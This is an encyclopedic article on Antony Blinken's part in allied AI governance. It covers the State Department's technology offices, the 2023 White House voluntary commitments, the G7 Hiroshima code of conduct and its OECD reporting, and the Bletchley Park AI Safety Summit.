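# Antony Blinken and allied AI governance: the G7 code of conduct, the Bletchley summit and the AI safety institutes

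## Blinken's case for allied AI rules and the offices that carried it out

Antony Blinken was United States secretary of state under President Joe Biden from January 2021 to January 2025, and had been deputy secretary of state in the Obama administration. During his last two years in office, the United States and its allies made their first joint arrangements for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2023 the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part) issued a code of conduct for AI developers. Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park a few days later. In November 2024 a network of government institutes that test AI models met for the first time.

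Blinken argued for allied cooperation on AI rules in speeches and articles, and he set up the State Department offices that promoted it abroad. The White House obtained the promises from AI companies that he wanted allies to build on, and the Commerce Department ran the US AI Safety Institute, the American body for testing advanced models. Because the work was split among them, it is hard to say how much Blinken contributed to the result.

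### The two offices

Blinken was interested in the subject before ChatGPT was released. At a conference in July 2021, he called for technology partnerships among democracies and argued that it was not enough to "highlight the horrors of techno-authoritarianism", as Peterson (2021) reported in *Secretary of State Tony Blinken Sets Out Vision for Global Technology Diplomacy*. He did not yet have a staff for this work.

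The State Department opened its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in 2022. Nathaniel Fick, a former Marine officer who had run a cybersecurity software company, became its first ambassador that September. He also oversaw the smaller Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which opened on 3 January 2023 and handled AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Blinken created the office because such technologies had become "an integral part of the conduct of U.S. foreign policy", according to the department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023). Seth Center, a historian and national security specialist, built it up as deputy envoy, ExecutiveGov reported in *State Department's New Office for Critical, Emerging Technology Begins Operations*.

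Blinken had given the two offices the mission "to shape the terms of the technology future" and to carry the administration's industrial and innovation strategy into the rest of the world, according to Fick's *Statement for the Record* (2023) for a Senate hearing. Blinken's department was thus promoting a strategy that others had written. Biden's White House negotiated with the AI companies and produced the executive order on AI of October 2023, while the standards agency inside Commerce worked on testing. Fick's staff took the results to the G7, the United Nations and foreign capitals. In written answers after the hearing, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), Fick defined the department's role as "to advance U.S. AI policy in the international domain". He also asked for more staff and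 a dedicated foreign aid fund.

State did not even control all of the diplomacy. Shortly before the hearing, the US trade representative had stopped supporting several long-held American positions in the World Trade Organization's talks on electronic commerce, including the free flow of data across borders, limits on laws requiring companies to store data locally, protection of source code, and equal treatment of digital products. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Fick whether anyone had consulted him. "I read about the decision in the press, Senator," Fick replied. He was speaking for himself, so the exchange doesn't show that Blinken was also uninformed. But the trade representative was one of Blinken's co-chairs on the American side of the Trade and Technology Council, the US-EU forum where the administration hoped to align its technology rules with Europe's. When the committee asked in writing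 how the decision affected his work, Fick restated American support for an open internet but did not answer the question.

### The programme of July 2023

In July 2023, Biden announced voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust from seven leading AI companies. Days later, in the op-ed *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, Blinken and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, described the commitments as a starting point. They said the administration's next job was to "expand and internationalise" them through the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 talks on generative AI that Japan had begun that May. Those talks might lead to a code of conduct for companies and governments, along with common regulatory principles for states.

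The rest of the plan involved more governments. The United States would align its domestic approach with the EU's in the Trade and Technology Council. It would attend the British summit and work with other governments on "longer-term AI risks". It would also design the rules with developing countries, giving India a "critical role" through the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, while discussions continued at the UN.

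Fick gave the senators two reasons for starting with promises that nobody could enforce: they did not slow American companies down in a race with rival powers, and governments could get them quickly. He wanted businesses around the world to sign up, and the promises then to become the basis of "codes and frameworks for governments". The plan did at least move quickly, as the G7 published its code about three months after the op-ed.

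The drawback of this order was that each later partner had less to decide, because the content started with a text that the White House had agreed with American companies. Blinken and Raimondo called the voices of developing countries "crucial to the global discussion", yet those countries came in near the end, after the G7, the EU and the UK.

Benjamin Cardin, the committee's Democratic chairman, and James Risch, its senior Republican, both doubted that China or Russia would follow anybody's voluntary norms. Fick agreed that they probably wouldn't. His answer was to innovate faster, restrict exports of the most advanced chips, and build a coalition broad enough that countries outside its norms would look like outliers. But he conceded that controlling access to this kind of software was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". If North Korea could build nuclear weapons under sanctions,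 he said, it could certainly develop sophisticated software. On that view, allied rules could shape how friendly countries and their companies behaved and give them grounds to criticise others, but could not keep the technology away from a determined rival.

### Variable geometry

In a speech at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington on 13 September 2023, Blinken named the approach "diplomatic variable geometry". The United States would start with a problem and work backwards, "assembling the group of partners that's the right size and the right shape". Democracies were the "first port of call", but on some priorities the United States would "come up short" if it worked only with them. It would therefore also work with governments it disagreed with, provided they upheld international norms and helped with shared problems. His main example was support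 for Ukraine. More than 50 countries were supporting its defence, and 140 had voted with it at the UN.

The speech's short passage on AI closely followed the op-ed. Blinken called the voluntary commitments, which eight more companies had joined the day before, "the foundation for our engagement" with other countries, then turned to the G7, the British summit and the developing world. He argued more firmly than in July that poorer countries had to take part, because the norms would not be effective without a wide range of voices. The following week, at the UN General Assembly, he announced that the department would seek $15 million from Congress to help governments use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, hunger, health and other issues.

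A student reporter in the audience suggested in The SAIS Observer's *Sec. Blinken describes coalition-based diplomacy in inaugural lecture at 555 Penn auditorium* (2023) that variable geometry might become "harder and harder to pull off" as diplomacy with adversaries shrank. For AI, a more practical problem came first, because variable geometry was a method for choosing partners and didn't settle how one group's work fit with another's. By mid-November Fick was describing four "strands" that he wanted to bring together in one policy framework: the G7 code, Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the EU's AI Act, a binding law then in its final negotiations. Senator Todd Young asked who would take part, and observed that the administration had not decided.

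Fick described two options. The first was to form a new group of 12, 15 or 18 countries, "an alliance of techno democracies, if you will", which think tanks had been discussing. The second was to adapt existing alliances and partnerships to deal with technology, adding to them where necessary. He told Young that he, the department and "the Secretary" all preferred the second option, mostly for bureaucratic reasons. A new group would need a secretariat and give officials another set of meetings to attend. Fick wanted to put AI on the agenda of the bodies where allies already met. He cited NATO and AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and Britain, as examples of Blinken's variable geometry.

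This is Fick's report of what Blinken thought, but it fits the SAIS speech, in which Blinken praised the G7 as a "steering committee" for the most advanced democracies. It was only a preference, and a year later the United States launched a new grouping, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, because no existing body did that job. Washington did not choose every group, either. Britain, as host, decided to invite China to Bletchley. Variable geometry describes the pattern of these arrangements fairly well, but that does not mean Blinken designed the pattern.

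### Digital solidarity

At the same hearing Fick called for "digital solidarity", a phrase Blinken took up the following spring. Fick meant that allies would coordinate research spending and make their regulations compatible, so that companies could sell into one large market. He proposed this as an alternative to "digital sovereignty", roughly the idea that a country or bloc should control its own data, networks and technology suppliers. Some of America's closest European allies favoured digital sovereignty, but Fick said there was "no room" for it.

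Blinken (2024), in *2024 RSA Conference Address*, made the phrase "digital solidarity" official. He spoke to the cybersecurity industry in San Francisco on 6 May 2024, the day the State Department published an international cyberspace and digital strategy with digital solidarity as its "North Star". The speech covered much more than AI. Blinken wanted to use technology for development, write rules for it, help trusted companies compete abroad, build supply chains with partners, and keep a small number of sensitive technologies away from rivals. As an example of solidarity in practice, he said the United States, its partners and technology companies had helped Ukraine harden its networks and move vital government data to the cloud after Russia's invasion. His example of competing abroad was an undersea cable for the Pacific Islands, which the United States was backing with Australia, Japan,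 New Zealand and Taiwan.

Blinken presented AI diplomacy as a success. He said the G7 countries had adopted the "core elements" of American guidance, and that those elements now framed the wider international conversation. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly had also adopted by consensus its first stand-alone resolution on AI, which the United States introduced and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored. The resolution set out principles for safe and trustworthy AI and for its use in development.

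A European official could reasonably have read "solidarity" as partly a defense of American commercial interests. Blinken said the offer was open to any country or company that shared the vision, "not just American firms", but he also noted that the United States led the world in cloud computing. Aligning approaches with the EU, as the op-ed put it, seems to have meant in large part persuading the Europeans to regulate less. Fick had told senators that his team was pressing European governments "in every form" over the AI Act. He had recently argued to Germany's digital minister and President Emmanuel Macron of France that Europe had "regulated itself out of the cloud services era" and should not repeat the mistake.

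### The risks Blinken named

Blinken described different AI risks to different audiences. He made his last major statement on AI in office on 19 December 2024, when he chaired a UN Security Council debate on the subject in New York (*9821st meeting*, 2024). The table compares that statement with the op-ed and the list of AI risks in the RSA speech.

| Risk | Blinken and Raimondo, July 2023 | Blinken at RSA, May 2024 | UN Security Council, December 2024 |
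|---|---|---|---|
| False information or manipulation of opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repression or surveillance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Help in making a bioweapon | Yes | No | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lost jobs | No | Yes | No |
| Autonomous or malfunctioning weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| People losing control of AI systems in general | No | No | No |

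Surprisingly, Blinken's case for AI rules after 2023 leaves out the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons. He warned at RSA that cheap DNA synthesis could help someone create a lethal pathogen, but he raised this as a problem of synthetic biology and did not connect it to AI.

Loss of human control is missing from all three and from the SAIS speech. Blinken came closest to it at the Security Council, where he said that algorithms in weapons systems might malfunction and "accidentally spark a conflict". He wanted senior officials to oversee military AI, and he cited the statement by Biden and President Xi Jinping of China that only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These remarks were about weapons and did not address the broader possibility that capable AI systems might act against the intentions of the people running them.

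That morning, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Council that people must keep control of decisions and not hand humanity's future to "the black box of an algorithm". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took the opposite view of the danger and predicted that superintelligent systems would "remain under our control". Blinken spoke after both and did not address the broader question of human control, except to admit that nobody could fully predict AI's future.

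Perhaps Blinken thought the phrase "longer-term AI risks", which he used in the op-ed and again in similar form at SAIS, was enough. Or perhaps, as a foreign minister, he thought first about what governments and criminals do with a technology, since diplomacy can address those uses. Raimondo, his co-author, was more direct. In remarks published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, she told the Bletchley summit that the dangers of the most advanced AI included the risk that systems "may not operate as we intend".

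### The offices after January 2025

Fick left in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In April Blinken's successor, Marco Rubio, announced a reorganisation that moved the cyberspace bureau into the department's economic wing, as Defense One reported in *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025). The bureau had answered to the deputy secretary under Blinken, and Cybersecurity Dive called the change a demotion.

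On 11 July the State Department dismissed between nine and 11 people from the cyberspace bureau and all five civil servants in the special envoy's office, Cybersecurity Dive reported, though some Foreign Service officers stayed on there for the time being. Officials had told Congress that they would abolish the envoy's office and give its work to the bureau, but most of the subject experts lost their jobs before they could move, according to FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. A department spokesperson said many of the offices marked for closure were outdated or duplicated each other's work. Merry Walker, a diplomat who had served in the envoy's office, acknowledged some overlap but was surprised that the cuts reached AI teams while the White House was calling AI a priority.

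Rubio's department also divided the work that Blinken had put under one ambassador. The cybersecurity team went to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, while internet governance and digital economy policy stayed in what remained of the cyberspace bureau. Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called the split "a recipe for turf wars". The new bureau formally launched in March 2026 with five offices. Its work includes countering the misuse of AI, with a focus on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026).

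Experts had told Cybersecurity Dive that the digital solidarity strategy would probably collapse. A year later, Rubio instructed American diplomats to play down talk of a "kill switch" in US technology, Reuters reported in *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026). Much of the appeal of digital sovereignty comes from fear of such a switch.

Fick's old post stayed empty until 7 August 2026, when the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady, a telecommunications official, in a 51–47 vote on a package of more than 70 nominees. Cassady had told senators that the United States should work with "trusted partners" who also wanted digital systems to be open and secure, a message similar to Blinken's. But Matishak (2026) wrote in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* that it was unclear how much influence the job still carried.

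## The G7 code of conduct for AI developers

G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process on 19 May 2023, at their summit in Japan, to agree on safeguards for generative AI. On 30 October they published a voluntary Code of Conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In Fick's written answers to the Senate, the State Department claimed that all eleven were "directly inspired by" the promises the White House had obtained from AI companies that July. Most were, but the EU, Japan and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also shaped the text.

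### The Luleå draft

Blinken's clearest personal role came at the Trade and Technology Council meeting in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023. Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice president for digital and competition policy, announced there that the EU and the United States would draft a voluntary code for AI companies. She expected a draft "within the next few weeks", NY1 reported. Blinken told the same press conference that the council could help establish voluntary codes "open to all like-minded countries".

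Both wanted something to cover the years before laws took effect. At an event for companies and campaigners that day, Blinken spoke of "minding the gap" until governments could legislate. He also saw an advantage in having no old system for regulating AI, because people could think creatively and quickly about a new one. But he was a guest in the AI discussion. *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report* (Ford, 2023) lists him on the panel about green industry, while Vestager and Raimondo led the one on AI.

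The council's official statement, published by the White House (2023), did not mention a code. The two sides agreed only to pay special attention to generative AI in their existing joint work, which they said would "complement the G7 Hiroshima AI process".

The draft seems to have become part of the G7 talks. Raimondo had said at Luleå that the council's work would end up there, and *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023), on the legal blog Inside Privacy, described a plan to present the text to G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal. The council did not produce a rival code, and it endorsed the G7's in January 2024, according to a European Commission factsheet (2024). Neither side seems to have published a transatlantic draft, so it is hard to tell how much of the G7 text came from one.

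### From the White House to the G7

The White House published its own text before the G7 did. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, as WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) reported. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and promised to work with allies on an international code. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered much the same issues.

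Seven weeks later, on 7 September, the G7's digital ministers published ten draft principles that closely resembled the American list. They had not settled how to handle data protection and copyright, according to the G7's statement (2023). Five days later, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on to the American commitments. Raimondo and the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, convened the companies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

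By 30 October the G7 had turned the unsettled issues into an eleventh action and changed several of the others. The September draft had called for safety measures before deployment, and the final code extended them to a system's whole life. Negotiators added incident reporting to the action on sharing information. They also softened the action on technical standards, so that developers were to adopt them only "where appropriate". In a statement, the leaders welcomed the code, called on developers to commit to it and said they looked forward to the Bletchley summit two days later (G7, 2023).

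### Eleven actions and eight commitments

Most of the detail in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* concerns testing. Developers should test their systems at several points, especially before release, and use independent outsiders as well as their own staff. The dangers they should look for include:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
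- offensive cyber capabilities
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, disinformation and loss of privacy
- a chain reaction of harm that could affect a whole city

The code's closest reference to people losing control of AI is its mention of models that copy themselves. Blinken's own lists of risks left out loss of control.

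The table pairs each of the eleven actions with the closest American commitment. "Red-teaming" in the first row means testing by people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

| G7 action | Nearest US commitment | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life | 1. Internal and external red-teaming | Close; the G7 added nuclear weapons, disinformation and chain reactions |
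| 2. Deal with vulnerabilities and misuse after release | 4. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Close; the G7 added monitoring for misuse |
| 3. Report capabilities and limitations publicly | 6. Report capabilities and limitations publicly | Close |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | 2. Share information among companies and governments | Close |
| 5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management | None | The US text covers only disclosure of testing and safety procedures |
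| 6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders | 3. Invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Close, and partly word for word |
| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | 5. Help users identify AI-generated audio and visual content | Close; the G7 version is not limited to audio and visual content |
| 8. Prioritise research on reducing risks | 7. Prioritise research on societal risks | Close |
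| 9. Build AI for the world's greatest challenges | 8. Build AI for society's greatest challenges | Close |
| 10. Develop and adopt international technical standards | None | Standards appear in the detail of commitments 2 and 5 |
| 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | None | Commitment 7 mentions privacy; no commitment covers training data or copyright |

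All eight American commitments reappear in the code, and eight of its eleven actions have a close American counterpart. The shared wording is stronger evidence of borrowing than the shared topics, since any officials writing about AI in 2023 might have thought of security and watermarks. In both passages on hacking, developers are to consider "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", and the same remark follows, that such capabilities can be useful for defence. The sentences on detecting insider threats also match almost exactly.

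Blinken was right to say in his RSA speech that the G7 had adopted the "core elements" of American guidance. The written answers overstated American influence by tracing all eleven actions to Washington. Fick had been more accurate at the hearing itself, when he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the code "draws heavily from" the commitments.

Some important provisions of the G7 code also have no counterpart in the American document. Intellectual property appears in the American document only as something AI companies own and should protect from theft. The G7 also encouraged companies to respect other people's intellectual property, including copyrighted material. It asked them for standing governance policies too, so that they would have to explain how they make decisions about risk as well as how they tested a particular model.

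### The other authors

Japan started the process and ran it as that year's G7 president. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI credited Japan with using its presidency to bring about the review and said the result built on the White House commitments. Inflection was one of the seven American companies that first signed those commitments.

The OECD did much of the preparatory work for the code. Its staff compiled a report on generative AI in July and August 2023 with input from the G7 working group, and the ministers based their common view of the risks on it. The report's main concerns included privacy and intellectual property, so the eleventh action may owe more to that work than to anything from Washington. The code also builds on the AI principles the OECD adopted in 2019.

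The code's vocabulary shows European influence. The code refers repeatedly to the "placement on the market" of AI systems, a term from EU product law that the American commitments do not use. It also calls for a "risk-based approach", the basis of the EU's AI Act, though the United States had endorsed that idea at Luleå. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said the code reflected "EU values". The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) dates the Commission's work on the code from Luleå and says the EU developed the underlying principles jointly with the other G7 members.

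*Shaping Global AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the code builds on existing policies in all the G7 countries. The code could still have drawn heavily on American policy. The Americans had a finished text that leading companies had already accepted, which was a considerable advantage in talks that the G7 wanted to finish by the end of the year.

Blinken's own contribution is harder to establish. He argued for a code at Luleå and again in the July op-ed, but the G7's digital ministers handled the drafting, and there is little on record about what he did between July and October to get the American language adopted.

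### The EU AI Act

The code's timing suited American diplomats, who were trying to change the AI Act before the EU finished it. Fick gave the senators three complaints about the draft law. He said it predated ChatGPT, so events had partly overtaken it. He also said it would hinder police cooperation between the United States and Europe, for example on facial recognition at borders. Finally, companies on both sides of the Atlantic kept telling him that it did too little to protect intellectual property, which he thought would discourage people from building AI businesses in Europe.

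Senator Pete Ricketts explained that a European law worried Americans because companies often apply EU rules to their products everywhere, since running one version is easier than running two. If they did the same with AI, EU legislators would in effect be writing rules for American firms.

The voluntary code gave Washington an alternative to the EU's AI Act that it could cite. The written answers listed the code's publication before the Act's adoption as an achievement. The EU had joined a common approach based largely on an American text while its own legislators were still negotiating the Act. Fick also told Ricketts that Britain was "leaning very strongly toward our model".

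But the code was a weak tool for this purpose. Each jurisdiction could carry out the eleven actions in its own way. The Commission presented them as a complement to binding law, so European governments did not have to choose between the code and legislation. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, and the following month the Trade and Technology Council still encouraged developers to apply the G7 code, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024).

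American objections to European rules outlasted the Biden administration. In May 2025 the US Mission to the EU was among the critics of a separate European code of practice, which the Commission had ordered to help providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that, according to an official in the Commission's AI Office, American companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to that code since Trump took office.

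### Speed without enforcement

Fick had conceded to Senators Cardin and Risch that China and Russia would probably ignore voluntary rules. Risch then asked how anyone could make governments that misbehaved in public behave "in a laboratory with the door closed and locked and nobody looking." The same problem arises in enforcing rules on a company in California.

Fick defended voluntary rules by saying they came quickly and were only a first step. He was right about the speed. The G7 went from a summit communiqué to a finished code in just over five months, while the AI Act took about three years between the Commission's proposal and Parliament's approval.

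The "first step" part was always vaguer. When Cardin asked in writing whether the Hiroshima process would lead to anything more enforceable, the department replied that domestic regulations "may include enforceable actions" and could inform international discussions. It did not predict that the G7 would enforce anything, and the G7 next moved to recruit more supporters and ask companies for reports.

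On 2 May 2024, Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced a Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group supported by 49 countries and regions, CSIS noted. This was the kind of broad coalition Fick had described to Cardin, but most of its members belonged to the OECD, so it consisted largely of governments already close to the G7.

The G7 had promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring it, and in 2024, under Italy's presidency, members asked the OECD to design a monitoring system, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that advised on it. The system opened on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after Blinken left office. It is a questionnaire based on the code's eleven actions, and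 the OECD publishes the answers.

The OECD (2025) was encouraged by the first results. It analysed reports from 20 organisations and found that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risk, including adversarial testing and the use of AI tools to study how models behave. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had little structure. The companies also stressed that EU legislation influenced how they governed AI. This was roughly the outcome Ricketts had feared, even though the code was supposed to advance the American approach.

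None of this solves the problem of the locked laboratory that Risch raised. The OECD states on its list of submissions that it does not review or verify them, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. A careful report from a company that takes testing seriously is still useful because customers and researchers can compare it with what the company does, though nobody is responsible for doing so.

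### The code after Blinken

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, turned against this kind of diplomacy. It listed the G7 among international bodies that had proposed frameworks for governing AI, and said too many such efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas that did not fit American values. The plan did not single out the Hiroshima code. Still, less than two years earlier the State Department had called that code "a significant diplomatic achievement" for the American approach.

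American companies continued to file reports despite this. Amazon filed its first in October 2025, three months after the plan, and Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce had new reports published in October 2026.

The G7 also continued its work on the code. On 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire. It has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or only use AI, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents, according to the OECD (2026). It was mainly meant to make reporting easier for small and medium-sized businesses. More than 50 organisations promised to take part.

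The OECD published 35 reports in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 25 in 2025. Much of the growth came from France, which hosted the G7 that year. French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP, filed ten of the 35 reports, after filing none the year before. A Korean preparatory school reported in both years. The leaders wrote the code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", and few of the newcomers fit that description, though such organisations may well have good reasons to report how they use AI.

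Many companies with a closer connection to the code had not filed reports. Only seven of the 15 that signed the White House commitments in 2023 had ever reported: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Inflection AI had welcomed the code on the day it came out and Meta had advised on the questionnaire, yet neither had filed a report. Mistral AI, France's best-known developer, had promised one in May but did not appear on the list. No Chinese company appeared on it either.

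## The United States at the Bletchley Park summit

Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and campaign groups attended. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States, and she and Raimondo made the main American announcements. Blinken did not lead the delegation, and Fick represented the State Department.

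### The American delegation

The White House said beforehand that Harris would "represent the United States" on the summit's second day. In May she had called in the chief executives of AI companies for talks that led to the voluntary commitments, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on her trip. She spent 1 November in London, where she gave a speech at the American embassy and met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The next day she attended two sessions at Bletchley.

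In her summit speech, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo announced that her department would set up a US AI Safety Institute and form a partnership with the new British one. In London, Harris announced the same institute. Two weeks later, Fick told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he had attended the summit, but he didn't describe any negotiating he had done there.

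Blinken's absence means little by itself. In many governments, technology ministers handled AI. China, for example, sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. The war in Gaza, then less than four weeks old, was also presumably taking up much of Blinken's time, and most of the reporters' questions to Harris at Bletchley were about it.

Blinken said little about the summit in public. In July he and Raimondo wrote that the United States "looks forward to participating", and he mentioned the summit briefly at SAIS in September. Any later remarks he made about it are hard to find. In May 2024, when he told the RSA audience where American ideas on AI had caught on, he named the G7 and the UN resolution but not the Bletchley Declaration.

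### Two agreements

The summit produced two main texts. All the governments present accepted the Bletchley Declaration, while a smaller group of allies and partners joined AI companies in a statement on safety testing.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Safety testing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 November | 2 November |
| Governments | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU |
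| Companies | None | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI |
| Main subject | Understanding the risks of frontier AI | Testing frontier models before and after release |

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The latter means that a system might not do what people want, and people might be unable to stop it. The US government signed the declaration, acknowledging this second risk, which Blinken's own lists of risks left out.

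The signatories agreed to identify the risks they shared and study them together. Each would develop its own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ". They also agreed to support a network of scientific research and to meet again in 2024. They did not agree to any limits on what companies could build or governments could use.

The countries' most concrete project was a report on the state of AI science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Every country at the summit agreed to nominate experts to advise on it. Sunak said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the idea.

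According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), members of the smaller group accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders tested frontier models developed in their countries. The tests would cover dangers to national security, public safety and society. Governments planned to build up their own testing staff, work towards common methods and, when safe, share results with other countries where a model would be used. Developers would still be responsible for designing and running their own tests.

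Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a "landmark agreement" to test new models together before release. The wording is weaker, since governments "plan" to take most of these steps, some only "depending on their circumstances", and no company explicitly promises to hand over a model. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) has a firmer version, in which the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Even the weaker version was a change, because companies had mostly tested their own products until then.

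Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Another proposal was to presume certain models dangerous until proven safe. The participants left both proposals for later summits.

The two texts fit Blinken's "variable geometry" well. A wide group agreed that a problem existed, and a narrower one took on the sensitive work, though Britain convened both groups.

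### The dispute over China

Newsday (2023) reported that Sunak invited China despite protests from some members of his own Conservative Party. After China signed, he told the summit that both those who had opposed the invitation and those who had thought Beijing would never agree to anything were wrong.

Wu told delegates that AI was "uncertain, unexplainable and lacks transparency". He also wanted countries to share knowledge and make AI publicly available under open-source terms. Bengio warned that once developers released an open-source system, "anybody can use it and tune it for malicious purposes", and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, said countries disagreed significantly on the issue. The signatories left the issue out of the Declaration.

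In Washington, the objection to China's participation was about human rights. After the November hearing, Cardin sent Fick a written question noting that the Chinese government had used facial recognition and social scoring for mass surveillance and repression, particularly of Uyghurs and Tibetans. He asked whether it was appropriate for China to take part and how the United States and China could have agreed to the same principles.

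Fick answered that the British had decided to invite China. He did not say directly whether that decision was right, but he defended the result. He wrote that China had endorsed a text that explicitly mentioned human rights and transparency, and that this "helps align international norms with U.S. national interests".

Fick was right that the Declaration mentions human rights and transparency. The signatories welcomed efforts to protect human rights and listed both among the issues they called "critically important". But this language is in the opening paragraphs, before the Declaration turns to frontier AI, and the joint agenda at the end covers only frontier risks. The signatories asked for transparency about how developers measure and manage dangerous capabilities, which has little to do with how police use cameras. The Declaration doesn't mention surveillance, and China could keep every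 promise in it without removing any cameras in Xinjiang. It also doesn't mention freedom of expression, which Senator Brian Schatz raised in a similar question.

The language may still have helped American diplomats, who could now quote a text that Beijing had signed when they criticised China's conduct. But Chinese officials could just as easily cite their signature as evidence of good behaviour.

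At the summit, Raimondo made a better argument for talking to China. She recalled that the superpowers had worked together on nuclear dangers, and said that preventing the misuse of AI would take a commitment from every country. Sunak agreed that a serious strategy had to "begin with engaging all the world's leading AI powers". If they were right, the valuable part of what China signed was the passage on catastrophic harm and control, because a dangerous Chinese model could hurt Americans however carefully American companies behaved. Fick came close to this point when he wrote that the broad support for the Declaration showed that countries could agree on some norms despite other disagreements.

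A signature at Bletchley was weak evidence of agreement, since the United States and China both signed. But when Senator Tim Kaine asked about Australia's approach to regulation, Fick replied that Australia had signed at Bletchley, "and so I think we are fully aligned".

### Harris's case for present harms

While delegates at Bletchley discussed frontier AI, Harris argued in London for a wider definition of AI safety. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity, but did not mention the risk of losing control of AI.

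Harris then turned to people whom AI was already harming. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an older man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his health plan, for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, or for a family when biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison. She also asked whether a flood of disinformation was not existential for democracy. She concluded that safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

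This is persuasive as a claim about who deserves protection, but as a definition of safety it combines problems that need different remedies. Testing a frontier model before release would probably not help the man who lost his health plan, since the software involved may be much simpler. He needs a way to appeal. Harris could point to draft rules the administration was publishing, under which federal agencies would assess the effects of their own AI systems and let people challenge the harm they caused, but those rules would not bind a private insurer.

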